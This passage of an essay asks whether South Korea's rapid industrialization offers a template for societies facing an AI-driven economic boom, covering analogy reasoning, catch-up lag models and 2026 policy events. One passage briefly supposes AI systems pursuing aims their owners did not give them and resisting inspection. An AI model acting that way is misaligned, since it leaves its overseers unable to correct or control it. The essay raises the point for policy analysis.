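Which factors are critical also depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. A farmer's daughter who moved to a flat in Seoul in 1970 and took a job in a wig factory did not need to know how earlier countries had industrialized, so her experience is fair evidence that ordinary people can adjust to new work, homes and habits within a few years. It is much poorer evidence that a government could design a pension system in time, because a foreign model could have saved the government years of work.

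The philosopher John Norton rejects general tests of this kind. He thinks a good analogy always rests on some particular fact that covers both cases. For example, Galileo saw points of light on the dark part of the moon and inferred mountains, because sunlight casts shadows on the moon as it does on Earth. A fact that covered both South Korea and an AI boom might be that people put up with upheaval as long as their own pay keeps rising. If that were established, wage forecasts would matter more than any further evidence about South Korea. Bartha replies that in many analogies people don't yet know the general fact and are hoping to find it. Bartha's account fits this case better, since historians have no established law about when societies hold together.

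### Why failures count for more than successes

An example with invented probabilities also shows how a template affects the evidence. A society is robust here if it could cope with very fast change without a template, and fragile if it could not. Suppose that, with a template, robust societies cope 95% of the time and fragile ones cope 70% of the time because the template helps them.

Take 100 robust societies and 100 fragile ones and give them all a template. Of the robust ones 95 cope, and of the fragile ones 70 do. An observer who sees that a society coped, and knows nothing else about it, should therefore put the chance that it is robust at

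0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70) = 58%

That is only slightly better than the even odds the observer began with. But 5 robust societies and 30 fragile ones fail, so after seeing a failure the observer should put the chance of robustness at 5 in 35, or 14%. Failure is more informative than success because most societies of both kinds succeed, while fragile ones are six times as likely to fail.

The result depends heavily on how often a template carries a fragile society through.

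| Chance that a fragile society copes with a template | Chance of robustness after a success | Chance of robustness after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 70% | 58% | 14% |
| 40% | 70% | 8% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% |

In the bottom row, fragile societies rarely cope even with a template, so a success is strong evidence of robustness. South Korea should therefore reassure only people who think templates help a society little. Pritchett and colleagues think countries can seldom copy courts, schools and welfare offices successfully, which is a reason to prefer the lower rows. We can't tell from the historical record which row is right, because we would need a separate way to tell which latecomers were robust.

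How strongly a failure counts against robustness depends on a different assumption, that robust societies almost never fail when they have a template. If they coped only 80% of the time, a failure would lower the chance of robustness from 50% to 40%, not to 14%. This matters for Russia in the 1990s, where the death rate rose sharply even though the country had working market economies to study. The collapse of the Soviet economy might have overwhelmed a robust society too.

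We can combine several cases by assuming, very crudely, that modern societies are either all robust or all fragile. With the original figures, five independent successes would raise the chance that they are robust from 50% to 82%. A single failure would then lower it to 43%, below the initial 50%.

The East Asian successes are weaker evidence than five independent successes would be. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore all sold to the same American customers and had American protection during the Cold War. They are also well known because they succeeded. If a list could include only societies that coped, every society on it would have coped whether it was robust or fragile, so reading the list should leave the odds that a society is robust at 50%. The real bias is milder, because researchers chose these countries for their growth without checking how well they had coped.

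This argument also risks counting South Korea twice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the facts an analogy rests on are usually already known, which makes it hard to use the analogy as new evidence. Bartha concludes that an analogy can justify taking a hypothesis seriously from the start but cannot confirm it afterwards, while Hesse thought that some analogies could do both. The example above avoids part of this difficulty by treating each society's record as a fresh observation. But almost everyone who argues about AI already knows about South Korea, and a person who chose even odds partly because East Asia turned out well would be counting the same evidence again.

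### Better starting conditions

Defenders of the precedent can reply that today's leading countries would start from a far stronger position. The figures below are rounded, and the income figures are estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

| | South Korea, about 1960 | United States, recent years |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person, in 1990 dollars | 1,200 | 31,000 (in 2008) |
| Average schooling of adults | 4 years | 13 years |
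| Life expectancy | 55 years | 79 years |
| Median age | 19 | 39 |
| Share of workers in farming | Over 60% | Under 2% |

South Korea was also badly governed. A student uprising drove out its president in 1960, and the army seized power the next year. The United States, by contrast, has courts, tax offices and statistical agencies with generations of experience, and it already pays pensions and unemployment benefits.

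Differences like these can strengthen an analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the scientist Christopher McKay. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, so perhaps simple organisms could live on Mars. Present-day Mars is as cold as Antarctica, while ancient Mars was probably warmer. The argument is stronger for ancient Mars, even though it resembles Antarctica less, because the microbes survived in spite of the cold. Similarly, South Koreans coped despite poverty and poor schooling, so a rich country that matched theirs in other respects should find it easier.

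Much of the reassurance in this reply, though, comes from American wealth rather than from South Korea. Suppose someone looks at American wealth and institutions and puts the chance that the country is robust at 80%. If South Korea's success counts as evidence about American robustness at the full strength assumed earlier, the chance rises only to 84%.

Wealth also both helps and hurts with one test of coping, which is keeping most people's living conditions from falling. A South Korean who left a small farm for a factory usually earned more. An American accountant who lost a job to AI would lose a much higher income than the farmer had, and would probably still have a mortgage to pay. The age of the population has mixed effects too. Younger workers can retrain more easily, but more Americans already live on pensions, which protects them from job loss but makes them depend on taxes paid by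 people who still work.

### Differences that may matter more than the template

Even a perfect template might not help a society with too little time to use it. South Korea had thirty years, and some AI forecasts fit a similar amount of growth into ten. A parliament that needs four years to pass a pension law and ten to correct the law's mistakes could manage at South Korea's pace. At three times that pace, the economy would have changed too much for the law to suit it by the time the corrections were made.

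South Korea could also rely on other economies that were not going through the same change. When it ran short of dollars in 1997, the International Monetary Fund put together loans of more than $50 billion, and customers in the United States and Europe kept buying its exports. If AI disrupted most large economies in the same few years, they would all want help at once. This is partly a loss of the template, which included outside lenders and markets. But a detailed plan for the transition would not solve the problem, because someone outside the disruption would still need money to lend.

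The most unusual difference is that AI systems can act. Unlike a steel mill, they can negotiate contracts or persuade voters. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that comparing AI systems to tools misleads policymakers, because these systems shape society in ways that nobody can fully predict or attribute to any single person. After the Sampoong department store collapsed in 1995, South Korean courts could trace the illegal alterations to its owner and send him to prison. If interactions among thousands of AI systems caused a similar disaster, courts might be unable to trace it to anyone's decision.

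This difference is less of a break with the past than it first appears, because companies and markets already cause harm that no individual chose. Governments have found ways to regulate them, such as making firms pay for injuries regardless of fault. The difference becomes much larger if AI systems pursue aims that their owners did not give them, because South Korea never had to inspect factories that could resist independently of the people running them.

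Makrehchi, who argues from history that societies eventually learn to govern disruptive change, accepts that AI's speed and agency could make it different. He proposes watching how labour markets, schools and the law respond. If they adapt within years, AI is following the older pattern, and if it overwhelms them within months, it probably is not. This test is more useful than a longer list of similarities because it relies on what AI does. But it gives little warning, since by the time a school system was visibly overwhelmed, some children would already have lost years of education.

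### What a weak analogy is still good for

South Korea's history may be very different from an AI transformation, but it still sets a lower bound on what societies can withstand. At least one society could live through a generation of 7% annual growth in average income under good conditions, including having a template to follow.

A case can also reveal a mechanism that operates elsewhere. Pietsch, in *A causal approach to analogy*, distinguishes predictive analogies from conceptual ones, and a comparison that is useless for prediction can still help people see what to look for. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that compares AI with nuclear weapons, reaches a similar conclusion. It reports the objections that there has been only one nuclear age and that its historical record may be biased, but finds uses for the comparison beyond copying particular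 treaties. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, the Soviet Union rejected the American plan for atomic energy. Researchers in this field treat that rejection as a warning against AI rules that would lock in one country's lead. The warning depends only on governments disliking permanent inferiority, so it applies even if computer chips are not much like uranium.

South Korea's national pension came too late for many old people because they had to earn it through years of contributions from their wages. Any income scheme that works this way would be too slow in an AI boom that shrank wages within a decade. A government could avoid the delay by paying people out of general taxation from the start. South Korea began paying most of its old people this way in 2008.

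## Whether anyone will have a template in an AI transformation

A government that met mass automation ten years after the leading countries could study those countries' income schemes and copy the ones that worked. Most governments may be in that position. The United States and China together have over 80% of the world's AI supercomputing power (Nagar and Eaves, 2026, *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*), so a boom would probably start there. Other countries would then have leaders to copy, as South Korea did, though those leaders might still be in the middle of their own transformation.

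### How far behind the followers would be

Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, models how AI might spread from rich countries to poorer ones. Production in the model is a long list of tasks, and a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine is cheaper than a person. Machine costs keep falling, so firms automate more and more tasks. Firms in a poorer country do the same some years later, because they pay lower wages and it costs them more to finance, power and repair machines. The lag in years is

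*D* = *h* × log₂(*R*)

where *h* is the number of years it takes machine costs to halve. *R* is the cost of machines relative to labour in the poorer country, divided by the same ratio in the rich one. If *R* is 10 and costs halve every three years, the lag is about ten years.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post that accompanies the model, gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year to run. It saves money if it replaces a worker who costs $65,000 in Seattle, but not one who costs $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi. If the robot's cost halved every three years, the employer in Lilongwe would have to wait about fourteen years before switching. The real delay might be shorter, because workers in poor countries often produce less per hour, so their labour is not as cheap as their wages suggest.

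A fixed lag in years leads to a growing gap in income. The post compares this to the Tour de France, where a rider thirty seconds behind the leader falls further back on a descent, because both are moving faster. In the model, AI eventually adds the same amount, *B*, to annual growth everywhere, but reaches the poorer country *D* years late. The delay leaves that country's income lower by a factor of

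e^(*B* × *D*)

In Latham-Proença's central case, growth at the frontier rises from 2% to 18% over fifteen years, so *B* is 0.16. With a ten-year lag, the factor is e^1.6, or 4.95. This factor compares a single poor economy with and without the delay. The gap between rich and poor countries would widen slightly less, by a factor of about 4.4 over 25 years, because poorer countries in the model get half a percentage point more growth from other sources.

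The result depends heavily on how much work machines take over. Latham-Proença took the 18% growth rate from a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which machines can do everything. If machines took over half the work people do now, growth would reach 7.7%, and the same ten-year delay would reduce the poorer country's income by a factor of only 1.8.

The best evidence on the length of the lag comes from the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who studied 25 technologies in 139 countries over about two centuries. On average, a technology reached a country 42 years after it was invented, but recent technologies spread much faster. The table shows the years from invention to arrival in early-adopting countries (the 10th percentile) and late-adopting ones (the 90th).

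| Technology | Early adopters | Late adopters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| Personal computers | 11 | 17 | 6 |
| Mobile phones | 11 | 19 | 8 |

Arrival only means that somebody in the country has started using the technology. Comin and Mestieri found that non-Western countries used new technologies less than half as intensively as Western ones on average, and that this difference had grown. They attribute most of the divergence in incomes since the mid-nineteenth century to it. Latham-Proença therefore adds a few years to the six or eight in the table to get ten, and considers fifteen or twenty real possibilities.

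Treating lower use as a delay may be too optimistic. If firms in a poor country never used AI as heavily as firms in the leading countries, the country would be moving towards a different end state, and the leaders' experience would be a worse guide. However, the prospect of 18% annual growth, which did not exist with tractors or telephones, might persuade governments and firms to adopt AI sooner, although they would still need the electricity and the engineers.

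### How much of the example they would see

The model can also show how far the leaders would have got when the followers began. It assumes that automation in the leading countries follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again at the end. The share of the eventual automation they have completed by year *t* of a transition lasting *T* years is

[σ(6(*t*/*T* − ½)) − σ(−3)] / [σ(3) − σ(−3)], where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*u*))

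With a fifteen-year transition and a ten-year lag, the followers start when *t* is 10. The formula then gives (0.731 − 0.047) / (0.953 − 0.047), or about three-quarters. The followers would be copying an unfinished example, because although the leaders would already be growing by about 12% a year, nobody would know yet how people in a fully automated country get an income or keep their government accountable.

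The followers would find out soon. Five years later, the leaders would have finished automating, while the followers would be only about a quarter done. But the followers would still know little about harms that take a generation to appear, such as a pension system that fails people who are now thirty.

Other lags give very different results.

| Lag | Factor by which the delay lowers the follower's income | Share of the leaders' automation complete when the follower starts |
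|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.4 | 6% |
| 5 years | 2.2 | 24% |
| 10 years | 5.0 | 76% |
| 15 years | 11.0 | 100% |

A country that adopts AI late can study a finished example, but in the meantime it is much poorer than if it had adopted quickly with almost nothing to copy. The chance to learn from others is not a good reason to delay. Latham-Proença values each year of faster adoption in developing countries as highly as saving about 115 million lives, using Coefficient Giving's method for comparing income with health. That estimate leaves out anything a country might learn by waiting, but the lessons would have to be extremely valuable to outweigh the benefit of adopting sooner.

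If progress were faster, followers might see just as much of the leaders' transition but have less time to learn from it. In the model, if machine costs fell twice as fast, the leaders' transition and the followers' lag would both be half as long. Followers would still begin when the leaders were three-quarters of the way through, but they would have five years instead of ten to study the example and pass their own laws.

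Nagar and Eaves, who study government and technology at University College London, similarly think that governments can learn from the leaders' best practice if AI advances slowly and spreads widely. If it advances quickly in a few countries, they expect institutions to diverge. The United States and probably China would be writing rules for trade between AI agents while other governments were still trying to get their people online.

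A follower would also have to adapt what it copied. The United States could tax AI companies based there to pay for people's incomes, but a country that rented its AI from those companies might have to find the money elsewhere, much as the late industrializers Gerschenkron studied found substitutes for capital they lacked. Some useful examples may come from outside the leading countries. Nagar and Eaves suggest that poorer countries could build on India's digital payment system, which has brought financial services to millions of people who had little access to banks.

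### Whether copying would speed up too

The ten-year lag comes from a period when people did both the inventing and the copying. If AI did the inventing, followers might fall much further behind, unless AI also helped them copy.

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson says that a leading country whose growth kept accelerating could come to produce nearly all of the world's output, but he thinks copying might prevent this. For instance, American AI companies would want to sell their services to German manufacturers because Germany has factories and skilled workers. Many new robots would then be made in Germany, where other firms could learn from them.

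Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI development, disagreed. He argued that if AI made progress in the leading country a hundred times faster, German engineers would still need months or years to take a new machine apart, work out how it was made and start producing it, and by then the machine would be obsolete. Davidson asked why AI should speed up designing a machine from scratch more than designing one with a finished example to study.

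Kokotajlo had assumed that only the leading country had superhuman AI, while Davidson had assumed that German engineers could use powerful American or Chinese systems. Davidson then accepted that if AI was improving extremely fast, Chinese systems six months behind the best might not be good enough for Germany to keep up. Kokotajlo accepted that followers could perhaps almost catch up if AI progress levelled off while the industrial boom continued for many years, but did not expect events to happen in that order.

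Kokotajlo had earlier argued, in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), that a modest lead in AI could become an overwhelming one, but later found a mistake in the argument. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the mistake with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart, like the cyclists on the descent. If most of the ideas that each AI project uses are public, the gap in seconds shrinks, as if a strong wind were pushing both cars.

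The dispute therefore depends mostly on access to the best AI. If the leading country's companies compete to sell their best AI abroad, followers can copy with tools nearly as good as those the inventors used. If one company or government keeps the best systems for itself, Kokotajlo's pessimism is much easier to defend. Access may matter less for copying institutions. A German official can read an American law on the day it passes, but the German parliament would still have to debate it and German officials would have to learn how to administer it.

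### Trial and error in a compressed decade

The leaders would have to learn from their own mistakes, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt they would have enough time. To show why, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 taking place in ten years. The Second World War would take about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have twenty minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier choice.

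Faster change would be difficult because human thinking and election cycles would not speed up with it. For the people in charge, it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that institutions could no longer rely on their usual method of trying something, living with the results and correcting it over a lifetime.

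They hope that AI can make up for some of the lost time. AI advisers might predict the effects of a policy, check politicians' arguments or find agreements that rival countries had missed. But procurement and data rules often prevent officials who handle sensitive work from using the best commercial systems. Politicians may also ignore good advice, as they sometimes do now when they choose advisers for loyalty.

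Even a very good AI adviser could not fully replace a template, because nobody has data on how people behave in a country where most of them no longer need to work. The adviser could compare every pension and benefit scheme ever tried and draft a new one overnight, but its predictions would be least reliable where governments most needed them. It might be more useful for running small trials quickly. For example, a city could pay several thousand residents under different schemes and have AI analyse the results every week.

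MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to do some of the work before a boom starts, because a treaty takes years to negotiate and some bargains are only possible while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed fifth of the future's power and resources to a one-in-five chance of having everything. Once one of them was clearly ahead, it would have little reason to accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse would leave other jobs, such as searching for new drugs, to later AI systems, which will be much better at them.

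### Policies that start when a threshold is crossed

Trammell makes a related proposal that legislators agree in advance on what will happen in different circumstances, since the economy might change much faster than they can act. For example, a parliament could pass a basic income that starts paying out only if the share of national income going to owners of capital rises above 80%. People who expect wages to collapse could support it, and so could people who think they won't, since it would cost almost nothing if they were right.

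The United States already has a modest version. Since 1970, unemployed people have been able to claim extra weeks of benefits when their state's unemployment rate passes certain levels. But these thresholds have often worked poorly, and Congress has repeatedly passed emergency extensions during recessions instead.

Choosing a good threshold is difficult. Suppose capital receives 40% of national income today and workers receive 60%. If payments began only when capital's share reached 80%, the workers' share would have fallen to 20% by then, and the economy would need to have tripled to keep their total pay the same. If it had only doubled, their total pay would have fallen by a third before anyone received a payment. A scheme that started when capital's share reached 50% and grew from there would be safer.

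MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on an earlier warning sign, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without one, each step might seem too small to justify a response. This sign would give governments more time than national income statistics would, but it would be weaker evidence of whether ordinary people needed help. It might therefore help governments decide when to prepare a benefit system, but not when to start payments.

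A threshold also works only if the law setting it is still in force when the economy reaches it. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required companies to report to the government when they trained models with more than a set amount of computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the events of 2026 that might have made it useful.

### Programmers as an early case

Leading countries may also be able to learn from the people whose work AI changes first. Latham-Proença expects that AI research and software could change within a few years, and allows about another decade for construction, factories, power and regulation. If that is right, AI will change programmers' work several years before it changes builders' work. Governments could watch whether firms keep hiring beginners, whether experienced programmers earn more or less, and how well those who lose their jobs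 find new ones. They could then improve retraining and unemployment pay before most other workers needed them.

This would be a template for an occupation, not for a country. A programmer who loses a job in 2027 can look for work in a hospital or a school, but that may be impossible later if machines are doing most jobs there too. Workers' taxes can support unemployed programmers, but far fewer taxpayers would be left to support an unemployed majority.

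Good early results could also be misleading, as the British handloom weavers' rising pay was, so governments would need to watch which tasks AI can do as well as what programmers earn.

### The case for expecting enough time

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), think leading countries will have time to learn in the ordinary way. They distinguish between inventing better AI, building useful products with it and getting people to change how they work. They expect the last step to take decades because organisations change slowly, especially where mistakes can kill people. Electricity did little for factory productivity for nearly forty years after the first power stations opened, since owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

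Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put less weight on forecasts than MacAskill and Moorhouse do. They want governments to build resilience, meaning the ability to notice harm early and limit it whatever form it takes. If they are right about the pace, the lack of a template matters much less. A government that needs five years to introduce a policy and find out whether it works could make eight attempts during a forty-year transformation, but only two during a ten-year one.

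AI has advanced very quickly since they wrote the essay, but their argument is about adoption, so this does not refute it. Even Latham-Proença, whose central case ends in full automation, allows fifteen years for it, largely because construction and reorganisation are slow. Fifteen years would give the same government three attempts. The electricity comparison may still be too reassuring, because factory owners in 1900 had to work out for themselves how to use electric motors, whereas an AI system may be able to help a firm redesign its work.

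Slow adoption also doesn't delay harms that need only a few users. A criminal group can exploit a new AI capability as soon as it gets access, while hospitals and banks take years to upgrade their defences. In that case, slower adoption by most organisations puts them in more danger.

### Cryptography and model controls in 2026

Something like this happened with cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. The companies had already told the American government and did not publish the details. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

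Governments already had a defence, designed for a different threat. Mathematicians had known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break much of the cryptography in common use. In 2016 the US standards agency, NIST, invited researchers around the world to propose replacements and attack one another's proposals, and it published the first finished standards in 2024. These post-quantum standards use different mathematics from the older cryptography, so the newly discovered weaknesses do not affect them.

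The American government could therefore give simple advice. On 2 December the National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to the new standards. Eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's guidance the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

But the solution was ready well before everyone had adopted it. Two years after NIST published the standards, even Anthropic and OpenAI did not plan to finish moving to them for several more years, though they now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Some of the damage from such delays may be permanent, because upgrading a network does not protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA's advisory, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai 2026), warned that adversaries are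 already collecting encrypted information to read once they can.

The new standards may also need to be replaced. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that organisations should judge their readiness by how easily they can switch encryption methods, not by how much they trust any one method. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor mean by resilience. In this case early preparation and resilience were both useful, and neither required anyone to predict that AI would find the weaknesses.

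The American government had no comparable plan for controlling advanced AI models. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any intention to require licences. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant to restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published on the legal site Lawfare, argued that the result was a licensing system in practice.

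Improvising let officials act within days, because export controls were already in force. But companies could not predict which models the government would allow, and outsiders could not judge whether withdrawing the two models had prevented any harm.

Cryptographers had a well-defined problem, more than twenty years' warning and a way to test each proposed solution by trying to break it. Officials deciding whether to release an AI model have no equally clear test, and neither do politicians deciding how people should live without wages. Some of this ignorance is avoidable, though. In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the government was keeping details of its framework for testing AI secret. If leading countries keep their rules secret, the countries following them could lack a template even when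 one exists.
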